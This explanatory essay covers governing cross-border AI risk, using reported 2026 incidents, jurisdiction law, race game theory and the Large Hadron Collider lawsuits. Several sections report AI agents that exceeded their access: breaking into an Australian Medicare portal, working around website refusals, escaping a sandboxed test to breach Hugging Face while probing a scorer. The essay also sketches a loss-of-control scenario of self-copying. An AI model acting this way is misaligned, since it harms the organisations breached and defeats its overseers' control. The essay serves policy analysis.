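# Governing AI risks that cross national borders

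## Where a state's power ends and where AI risks go

The companies that build the most capable AI models are based in a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China, and each is subject first to the law where it operates. A model that malfunctions or is misused can do damage anywhere with a network connection. Governing AI across borders means finding a way for the people who would be harmed to influence the people who decide on the risk. National law is the obvious tool, and a 2026 case shows how far it reaches.

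On 18 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a web browser to work through a task without a person approving each step. This one's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal between four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time. Without an account or password, it got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list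 of files, and wrote a small test file to the server and read it back. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach, and OpenAI did not notice it for almost two months. Its security team found it in a retrospective search through billions of training and evaluation runs, and had written up the incident by 12 August. The company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. A few days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach while attending the UN General Assembly in New York and complained about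 the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

When a parliamentary committee on AI took evidence in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Kwon said that OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, which act in ways their users did not intend (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said that staff had thought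 of it as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He said OpenAI had since begun to monitor its training runs in real time and had reported a further hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

The federal government had meanwhile ordered a rapid review by its own agencies. On 10 November it published and accepted all 18 recommendations but withheld the report and its findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) noted. The reviewers asked the government to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. They also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company took no reasonable steps to stop. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare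 breach* (2026) describes the offence and a planned regulator with power to impose penalties. Ministers plan to introduce a bill in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, told the committee that disclosure was at the companies' own discretion. That will remain the case until the bill passes.

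Albanese said in September that investigators would look at whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Several Australian specialists called for a prosecution in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). No charge had followed by the November announcement. The federal police reportedly told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. That detail may be unreliable because it comes from HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly machine-edited digest of other outlets' reporting.

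The legal action so far is American. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed a dangerous product without adequate safeguards or oversight. Two days later Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over apparent intrusions into banks by AI agents. 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*, a Bulgarian report drawing on Reuters, covers both cases. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has also demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios story relayed by Mediafax's *FTC investighează OpenAI și Anthropic*.

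### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power, which lawyers divide into the powers to make rules, hear cases and enforce decisions. Inside one country, the state usually has all three, so people rarely need to tell them apart, but they are separate in the Medicare case.

Australia can make rules about what happened. Its Criminal Code already forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, and the offence extends to conduct abroad that has a result in Australia. Being a Californian company would therefore not be enough to protect OpenAI from a charge. It would have a better defence in the wording of the offence, which requires that a person intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI did. According to The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own*, the law is clear when a person breaks in but unsettled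 when an agent does so unprompted. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that there should never be an argument that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia can create the proposed "failure to prevent" offence on its own, which would make liability depend on what precautions a company took rather than what it knew.

A state's courts can also hear cases against foreign defendants. Australian court rules allow a claimant to sue a foreign company over damage suffered in Australia and to serve the papers abroad. Services Australia could in principle sue for the cost of the clean-up, but the sum would be small because no personal data was lost. Albanese called the direct implications minor.

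Australia's weakness is enforcement. Its police cannot search an office in San Francisco or seize the logs of a training run, and its parliament had no practical way to make Altman travel to Australia. For any of that, Australia needs American officials to act on its behalf, through extradition or through mutual legal assistance, the procedure by which one state gathers evidence for another. A Californian court may recognise an Australian judgment for compensation, but American courts generally do not collect another country's fines. Without American help, Australia can act only on what OpenAI has in Australia, which is its local staff, contracts, revenue and access to customers. This gives Australia real leverage over a company that wants the Australian market, but it would have little over a developer with no business there.

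OpenAI has its headquarters in California, which can make the rules, hear the case and enforce the result, so Bonta's suit probably puts more pressure on the company than anything the Australian government has done. But Bonta acts for Californians, and any protection a settlement gives Australian hospitals would be a by-product.

### On what grounds a state may claim power

A state may regulate conduct only if it has some link to that conduct. The least disputed link is territory, which lets a state regulate what people do on its soil, including acts that only begin or end there. Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they operate. The most contested link is effects, where a state claims power over conduct abroad because of its consequences at home.

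The classic case is that of the *Lotus*, a French steamer that collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, ruled that Turkey had broken no rule of international law, since the effects of the officer's negligence had occurred on a Turkish vessel. The judges were far stricter about enforcement, holding that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore, but without such permission a foreign state could not arrest an AI executive who stays in California.

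Both the United States and Australia have grounds to claim jurisdiction over the Medicare breach. The United States can rely on territory and nationality, because an American company ran the agent. Australia can rely on the breach's effects there, and also on territory if the break-in is treated as completed in Australia. International law has no general rule that ranks these claims, so both states may regulate the same agent, even inconsistently, or both may choose not to regulate it.

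A treaty could fill the gap, but only between states that agree to it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 records the basic rule that a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, even if other states outvote it. Australia and the United States have both joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, so either can use it to ask the other for electronic evidence. China has not joined, so Australia could not have relied on the convention if the agent in the Medicare portal had belonged to a Chinese developer. Customary law, which grows out of the settled practice of states, can bind a state without its signature, and it includes the duty of states not to harm one another. As for warnings, the United States announced an incident channel with China in September 2026, but Australia is not part of it.

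### How developers make frontier AI, and where

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers produce these models through training runs, in which many thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The usual measure of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP, and outside estimates for the largest runs exceed 10^26. The chips and computing time together are called compute.

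In the first phase of training, the model learns to predict text. In a later phase, it attempts tasks such as fixing a program or finding a fact, while software scores the attempts and training reinforces whatever scored well. These tasks, and many of the tests that developers run before release, require tools and sometimes a live internet connection. A model can therefore act on other people's computers long before any customer has seen it. This happened in June, when the agent in the Medicare portal was an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

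Few companies develop frontier AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are Chinese. There are smaller developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, and a company's data centres may be in a different country from its engineers. A developer's home state is wherever it is based or carries out its work, and for nearly every government that is another country. This could change slightly. HeadTopics mentions Australia as a possible second location for training frontier models, with copyright law as the main obstacle. Training a model in Australia would give the Australian government the enforcement power it lacked over the Medicare agent.

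### Four routes from one state to another

AI development in one country can harm people in another in several ways, which need different controls. For example, a rule about products does not cover a test that goes wrong.

**Accidents during training or testing** happened repeatedly in 2026. The best known is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing in an environment meant to have no internet access got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* explains that the agents had a test to solve and concluded that Hugging Face would have the solution. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal answers. By METR's count,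 about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* also says that the incident happened during a security test and that no outside attacker directed it.

Anthropic has disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three other organisations' systems. Meta has had similar trouble with its own agents, according to Brangham and Norris in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short item on the small Ukrainian site bzh.life, claims that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May, but it cites only unnamed earlier reports.

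Not all of these incidents crossed a border. The intrusions into Australian government sites clearly did. Hugging Face is an American firm, so the attack on it was domestic if judged by the nationality of the companies, even though people all over the world use its service. The published accounts don't say which countries the organisations that Anthropic's and Google's models entered are in. OpenAI sent notices to more than 100 organisations "worldwide", so Australia is probably not the only foreign state affected. For now, learning how many others there are depends on what OpenAI finds in its own records and chooses to pass on.

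Helen Toner (2026), in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, called harm during internal testing a huge blind spot in AI policy. She runs a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. The Medicare case supports her view and shows that the problem is worse for foreign governments, because their strongest leverage over a company is the threat to shut it out of their market. A law that applies only when a company offers a product for sale would not have covered this agent.

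**Release of a product or of model weights** is the route across borders that most existing regulation addresses. A chatbot on a website is available in every country that does not block it, so its faults reach users in all of them. The developer can correct or withdraw the chatbot, but a court order to the developer cannot recover copies of published weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on Llama, a model that Meta had published under terms forbidding military use. A catastrophe traceable to one such release remains a forecast.

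**Misuse by third parties** has also occurred, and it can involve more than two states. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The developer was in one country, the attackers apparently in another, and the targets in several. Kwon told the Australian committee that someone else could do on purpose what OpenAI's agent did by accident. The most serious form of misuse, in which a model helps a small group make a biological weapon, is still a forecast.

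**Loss of control** means that an AI system keeps acting against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. Nobody has observed this in its full form, and researchers disagree widely about how likely it is. The incidents of 2026 had some of its features. At Hugging Face, many agents left their confinement and worked together. In Australia, according to Albanese, the agent found a way around the website's repeated refusals. OpenAI did not know about the Australian case for nearly two months. In both cases, though, the agents were running on computers that OpenAI controlled, and the company could have switched them off had it been watching. If a system copied itself to rented machines in a dozen countries, its developer could no longer switch it off this way. The legal power to seize or disconnect those machines would be split among a dozen governments, each able to act only on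 its own territory.

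## Why a state may accept risks that others would refuse

A developer's home state has the legal power to restrain it, a power Australia lacked over OpenAI. But the home state's government answers to its own people and mainly counts their gains and losses. Economists use the word externality for harm that an activity does to people other than those who decide on it. The textbook case is a factory that saves money by letting its waste run downstream. A government can tax or forbid the waste if the factory's owners and the people downstream all live under its law, but no authority has that power over two states.

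Suppose a hypothetical AI project would bring its home state $100 billion but carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs the world $50 trillion. The home state would bear a tenth of that loss, or $5 trillion. Its expected loss is therefore $50 billion, so it comes out $50 billion ahead on average. The world's expected loss is $500 billion, which leaves it $400 billion worse off on average after subtracting the $100 billion benefit.

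The home state in this example is not reckless by its own standards, since it would refuse the project if the chance of disaster were above 2 percent, the point at which its own expected loss exceeds its gain. A government that counted everyone's losses would refuse above 0.2 percent. Between those two figures, the home state goes ahead with a project that the rest of the world would stop if it could.

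The developer, in turn, has less to lose than its home state, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this with two competing AI firms, to which a disaster matters only because it ends their profits. They note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took any of society's losses into account. The company and its government therefore both leave foreigners' losses out of their decisions.

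The externality also affects how carefully people build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that AI development is not a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on choices about safeguards, testing and training. That is a fair objection to the example, but the home state would still spend too little on reducing the risk. Suppose it could halve the chance of disaster to 0.5 percent by spending another $40 billion on safety. This would save the world $250 billion in expected losses, but only $25 billion of that would go to the home state, so it would have no financial reason to fund the work.

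### A disaster that spares nobody

Many of the people most worried about frontier AI fear a disaster that would also kill whoever caused it. Suppose such a disaster destroyed everything everywhere, a loss of $4,000 trillion, of which $1,000 trillion fell on the home state (again, invented figures). The home state would then bear a quarter of the loss instead of a tenth. More importantly, a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 trillion costs it $10 trillion on average, a hundred times the benefit of the project, so even an entirely selfish government would refuse. It would go ahead only if it put the chance below 0.01 percent, while a government acting for the whole world would want it below 0.0025 percent.

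Selfishness now changes the threshold by a factor of four, but people's estimates of the danger differ by much more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) collects some of these estimates. Median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent. In surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. The paper's own model uses 15 percent, which is a judgement call, since none of the surveys produced that number. An official who thinks the chance is one in a million would approve the project, while a colleague who thinks it is 5 percent would be appalled, even if both care equally about foreigners.

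Some externality remains, because the disaster would also harm people not yet born, who have no vote anywhere. Leaders may also have private reasons to take the risk. A reader replying to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, pointed out that rapid progress in AI could determine whether a leader dies of old age or lives far longer. An elderly president who believed this might accept a risk that most of the country's young people would refuse.

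### How states' efforts add up

Protection from a global disaster is a public good, so nobody can be excluded from it once it exists. States are therefore tempted to free-ride, relying on others to provide the protection. A state that slows its own developers bears all of the lost business but shares the added safety with everyone. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes most states as more wary of regulating AI too much than too little, and calls this rational for small jurisdictions, which have to live with rules made elsewhere. Free-riding probably explains only part of this wariness, since most of these states have no frontier developer to regulate.

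How much free riding matters depends on how the efforts of different states combine. *Why Cooperate?* (2007), by the economist Scott Barrett, sorts global public goods this way. A **single best effort**, such as deflecting an asteroid, needs only one capable state or a small group. A **weakest-link** good depends on whoever contributes least. Smallpox, for example, could have spread again from the last country that had it. An **aggregate effort**, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, depends on the total of all states' efforts. **Mutual restraint** requires states to agree not to do something, such as test nuclear weapons.

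Different routes by which AI can do harm abroad can require different kinds of cooperation. Preventing accidents in training and testing is mostly an aggregate effort, because each developer that contains its agents prevents its own share of the incidents, whatever the others do. The United States alone could prevent a large part of them, since most frontier developers are American. The same is true of faults in a chatbot that its developer hosts.

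Published weights are closer to a weakest-link problem. If one company releases a dangerous model, other companies cannot undo the release by being cautious. For now, only a few states have developers that could make such a release, but that number will grow if training gets cheaper. Misuse is also a weakest-link problem, because attackers can pick the least guarded model available. Defence against misuse, however, can depend on the best single effort. A company that finds a flaw in widely used software and publishes a fix protects everyone who installs it, and the company may do so for its own benefit.

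Loss of control most resembles a problem of mutual restraint, at least while the only sure protection is not to build a system that nobody can control. A cheap and reliable method of control would change this. Finding the method would take a single best effort, since one laboratory could discover and publish it. Applying it would be a weakest-link problem, since every developer able to build such a system would have to use it.

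### When everyone means well

An actor may take a risk that others would refuse out of misjudgement as well as selfishness. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who care only about the common good. Any one of them can take a step that would affect them all, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. Their judgements contain errors, and the actor who most overrates the step is the most likely to take it. The others cannot undo it by being careful. The step therefore happens more often than it should, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

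The chance that at least one actor wrongly goes ahead rises quickly with the number of actors. If ten actors each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly going ahead, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore about 40 percent. With eight actors, the number of large American and Chinese developers named earlier, it is 34 percent. In practice, developers do not err independently, because they hire one another's staff and read the same research. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 5 percent. The true figure for any given decision lies between these extremes. The argument applies best to publishing weights, which one company can do alone and nobody can reverse.

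Bostrom and his two co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which an actor who finds that others in the same position are holding back should become less willing to act alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay in reply, argues that the historical record does not support the principle and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede this. The objection is serious for decisions with ordinary stakes, since much progress began with someone ignoring the consensus. It is weaker for a step that might kill everyone, because no one would be left to record a case in which that happened.

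### Races between two states

Governments usually justify not restraining their AI developers by saying that a rival would carry on. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models this as a simple game between two states. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each state chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One state gets AGI first and receives a larger payoff than the other. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by an amount c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

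The following table uses invented numbers in which coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Two states moving at the same pace have equal chances of coming first, but a state that accelerates alone has a 75 percent chance. Each cell shows State 1's expected payoff, followed by State 2's.

| | State 2: baseline | State 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 4 − c, 8 − c |
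| **State 1: accelerated** | 8 − c, 4 − c | 6 − c, 6 − c |

If c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. State 1 gets 7 instead of 6 by accelerating against a careful rival, and 5 instead of 3 by accelerating against a fast one. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states accelerate and get 5 each, though both would get 6 if both were careful. Barrett (1999) described the general problem that players lose the collective good when they play this game only once and have no central authority.

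If c is 3, a state that accelerates while its rival stays careful gets 5, less than the 6 it would get by staying careful too. But if its rival accelerates, it gets 3 by accelerating and 1 by staying careful. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each state wants to hold back provided that the other does. Neither has a reason to break an agreement it trusts, so the difficulty becomes verification, or how each state checks on the other. In the RAND model, the game becomes an assurance game when c exceeds the expected gain from accelerating alone, which is 2 in this table.

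The cost c includes only what the two racers would lose. If a disaster would do 1 unit of harm to each of them and 50 to the rest of the world, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and the table leaves out the 50. Other countries are safest when the racers themselves are in great danger, because the racers then have a selfish reason to stop. The racers' own incentives give the least protection against a disaster that they could survive but a poorer country could not. Abraham and her co-authors acknowledge a related limit of their model, which is that one country may be better than its rival at pushing the risk onto others.

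In a model where states choose again in every round until AGI arrives, restraint is easier to maintain if AGI is likely to be some way off and the careful pace brings large benefits in the meantime. At present, the fast pace brings very large financial rewards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth is in those shares.

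Researchers disagree about which of the two games the real race resembles. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma in which rivalry reduces safety work to the bare minimum. But its formula for what each state wants includes only that state's AI capability and its rival's. It leaves out the damage from losing control, which almost guarantees the conclusion. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if AI far beyond human ability would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it risks a war between great powers as well as loss of control, so states that value survival should prefer joint restraint. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. At RAND, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that adding cumulative existential risk to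 a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

The forum post mentioned earlier gives a rule for when a state should prefer a joint pause to building alone. The expected value of building alone is the benefit of winning times the chance of success, minus the harm of catastrophe times the chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state should prefer the pause once it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

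Roussel and his co-authors model two states that can each pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and one state may be ahead. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas make a joint pause stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing while the rival keeps racing makes sense only if catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad. When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races to overtake it. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its conclusion that a moratorium is becoming more plausible rests largely on summits and opinion polls from 2023 to 2025. In September 2026, President Donald Trump opposed slowing down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins",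 as Kumari (2026) reported from Reuters in *AI slow down*.

Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which two firms choose their speed at every moment instead of once. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the risk that racing creates is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race, and permanent restraint cannot hold. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at top speed is no longer stable, but restraint is. Between these thresholds, firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

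In this model, if safety research is already far behind, the leader never stops racing, so restraint has to start early. Restraint is also harder to maintain when firms can hide progress, because the longer a firm keeps an AI system private, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an unreleased internal system.

Experiments on AI races are newer and more artificial. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development earned more points in every round but raised the risk of losing everything at the end. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 68 each if they avoided disaster, so safety was better for the pair once the chance of disaster passed about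 13 percent. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put frontier language models into the same game and found that their strategies were more extreme than people's. In both experiments, a disaster harms only the player who took the risk. A game in which it also harmed bystanders would be closer to the problem between states.

### The case for staying ahead

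Supporters of rapid development point out that benefits cross borders too. If the project in the first example also brought other countries $500 billion in cheaper medicine and higher output, the world would gain $100 billion on average, so a foreign veto would do harm. Amodei (2026) makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that a developer who declines to build it denies people those benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers.

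Competition can also support safety. A company with revenue and its own frontier models can fund safety research and study realistic systems. Amodei calls his company's strategy a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be the most careful. This works only to the extent that customers notice safety and will pay for it. A hospital will pay for a model that does not leak its records, but it has little reason to pay more to stop a training run from getting into a foreign government's website. Amodei now thinks that the strategy is not enough and that developers must slow down.

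The Anthropic co-founder wants AI development to slow on the condition that the United States and its allies stay ahead of China throughout, and he supports restrictions on chip exports for that reason, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in compute. A developer with a two-year lead can use one year for testing and still finish first, but if only careful developers halt, someone else takes the lead. In a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company says that a shared halt would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped.

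Whether a cautious leader is safer than a shared halt depends on whether the leader uses its lead to be cautious. Nothing obliges it to, and a close rival gives it a reason not to. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it would be one of the leaders. An American lead may well be better than a Chinese one for a country like Australia, but Australians would still have no vote on how much of that lead is used for safety.

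## What national courts did about the Large Hadron Collider

People who have no vote on a foreign risk can still ask a judge to stop it. Between 2008 and 2012, a handful of them sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a physics experiment that they feared would destroy the Earth. The collider is a ring of superconducting magnets, 27 kilometres round and about 100 metres underground, that crosses the border between France and Switzerland. It accelerates two beams of protons to nearly the speed of light and makes them collide so that physicists can study the results. It belongs to CERN, a laboratory near Geneva that European states founded by treaty and that had 20 members at the time. Most physicists thought the fears were groundless, and the collider has since run for years without harming anybody. But several of the lawsuits failed for reasons unrelated to physics, and those reasons would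 also apply to lawsuits over better-founded fears.

### The suit in Hawaii

Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer living in Hawaii, had already sued to stop a smaller collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, first in California in 1999 and then in New York in 2000. According to *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010), the Californian courts said they had no power over what happens in New York, and the New York court threw out the second suit because the first was still going.

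In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, filed a complaint in the federal court in Honolulu without a lawyer. They sued CERN and the American bodies that had helped with the collider, chiefly the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. They feared that a collision might produce a strangelet, a speck of hypothetical "strange" matter, and start a runaway reaction that turned the planet into one large strangelet. They also feared that it might create a microscopic black hole into which the Earth would fall, or a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, which could set off another runaway reaction.

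The plaintiffs' legal claim was much more modest than their fears. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the human environment, but it does not forbid harmful projects. As the law professor Eric Johnson points out in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a win would only have brought a pause while officials wrote the statement.

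A US federal court can hear only the kinds of cases that the law assigns to it, and NEPA was the only federal law Wagner and Sancho cited. So the judge, Helen Gillmor, had to decide whether US involvement in the collider was a major federal action. Under earlier cases, that depended on how much of the money was federal and how much control federal officials had.

Gillmor considered both in her order in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii. The agencies had paid $531 million, or about 9 percent, of a construction cost that they put at $5.84 billion. In earlier cases, courts had found federal shares of 10, 6 and 1.6 percent too small. The agencies also planned to help run the collider. The National Science Foundation expected to spend another $87 million on the detectors, and the Department of Energy had budgeted $63 million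 for 2008 and $72 million for 2009. Gillmor left these sums out because only money that an agency has already handed over counts under the test. This is odd if the test is meant to show what a government can influence, since money it has yet to pay gives it more leverage than money it has spent.

The main evidence on control was a 1997 agreement between CERN and the agencies. American laboratories helped to build 38 of the collider's roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of its four detectors. In return the United States could send an observer to CERN's council, who could attend meetings and receive papers but not vote. By 2008 the American parts were finished and in Geneva. Wagner and Sancho disputed this account at the hearing on 2 September but gave the judge no substantial written evidence against it. Gillmor saw no reason to apply a different test to a project with an international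 partner, and neither did the Californian judge in *Friends of the Earth v. Mosbacher*, a 2007 case on American finance for energy projects abroad.

The claimants had also invoked a European document on the precautionary principle (erring on the side of caution when the science is uncertain) and a European Commission plan on science and society. Gillmor rejected this part of the claim at the hearing. Neither document had become part of American law, by treaty or otherwise. They might have had little force against CERN in Europe either, since CERN is not a European Union body and Switzerland is not a member of the Union.

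Gillmor dismissed the whole case on 26 September 2008. CERN had sent its first beams round the ring on 10 September, after the hearing. She acknowledged that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but held that Congress had not passed NEPA to bring that debate into federal court, and that people who object to a policy should use the political process. She meant the American political process, but she had just found that the American government had no vote at CERN.

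Cuniberti (2008), in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, calls the order disappointing for anyone interested in cross-border disputes, because it settles only whether a federal court had jurisdiction within the American system. A state court might have had jurisdiction, and the claimants had not argued the other grounds on which a federal court can hear a case. CERN never defended the case, but the Swiss embassy sent a letter saying that CERN disputed the court's jurisdiction because of how the claimants had delivered the complaint.

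### The appeal

The collider was already running at about half its design energy when Wagner's appeal was decided on 24 August 2010, according to *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010). In *Luis Sancho v. Us Department of Energy* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground. The three judges ruled that Wagner lacked standing, which is a claimant's right to be heard. In US federal courts, a claimant must show all three of an injury, a causal link to the defendant's conduct and a remedy that the court can give. Wagner did not show any of them.

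The judges found Wagner's injury speculative. A claimant who has not yet suffered harm must show a "credible threat", and he had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". The judges did not discuss strangelets or black holes in their short ruling. This requirement for a credible threat is awkward when the danger is disputed, because a judge has to form a view of the science to decide whether to hear arguments about it.

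A group of nuclear physicists, including two Nobel laureates, had urged the court to go further. They argued in a brief, summarised by the Atlantic Legal Foundation in *But the World Might Explode*, that Wagner had no particularised injury, meaning one that affected him personally. The judges did not adopt that argument, which might have left nobody with standing to sue to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone. The US Supreme Court had already avoided this problem in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), where it held that a state could sue over climate change even though the harm was widely shared.

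On causation, the judges said that CERN had proposed and built the collider and that the United States was only an observer, so if the collider destroyed the Earth, the missing American impact statement would not be the cause. On the remedy, they said that CERN was not a party to the case, because nobody had properly served it with the papers, so a ruling for Wagner would not affect its work. The physicists added in their brief that CERN would carry on even if the United States withdrew its tenth of the funding.

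These last two reasons do not depend on the physics. Even if Wagner had proved that the collider would destroy the Earth, he would still have lost, because the government he sued could not switch it off. The ruling is unpublished and does not bind later courts, but they must follow the three-part test it applies, which comes from the Supreme Court.

### The European suits

In Europe, a claimant could sue CERN itself or one of the states that ran it. A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from the laboratory, tried both. She sued CERN in Zurich in June 2008, but the Swiss courts dismissed the case because CERN is immune from suit in national courts. According to Johnson, CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France also forbid the authorities to enter its grounds or search its archives. Such treaties are meant to stop a host state from taking control of an organisation that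 belongs to many states, but they also prevented the courts closest to the collider from hearing a case against CERN.

CERN must offer some way of settling private disputes. The Swiss treaty requires only "appropriate methods of settlement", while the French one provides for arbitration of disputes that do not arise from contracts. Johnson found no sign that any objector had asked for arbitration, and he thought it might be pointless because CERN would control its form. He also argued, though nobody tested this in court, that CERN's immunity did not extend to the United States. He thought an Illinois court could have heard a case against CERN because Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, was due to process about an eighth of the collider's data.

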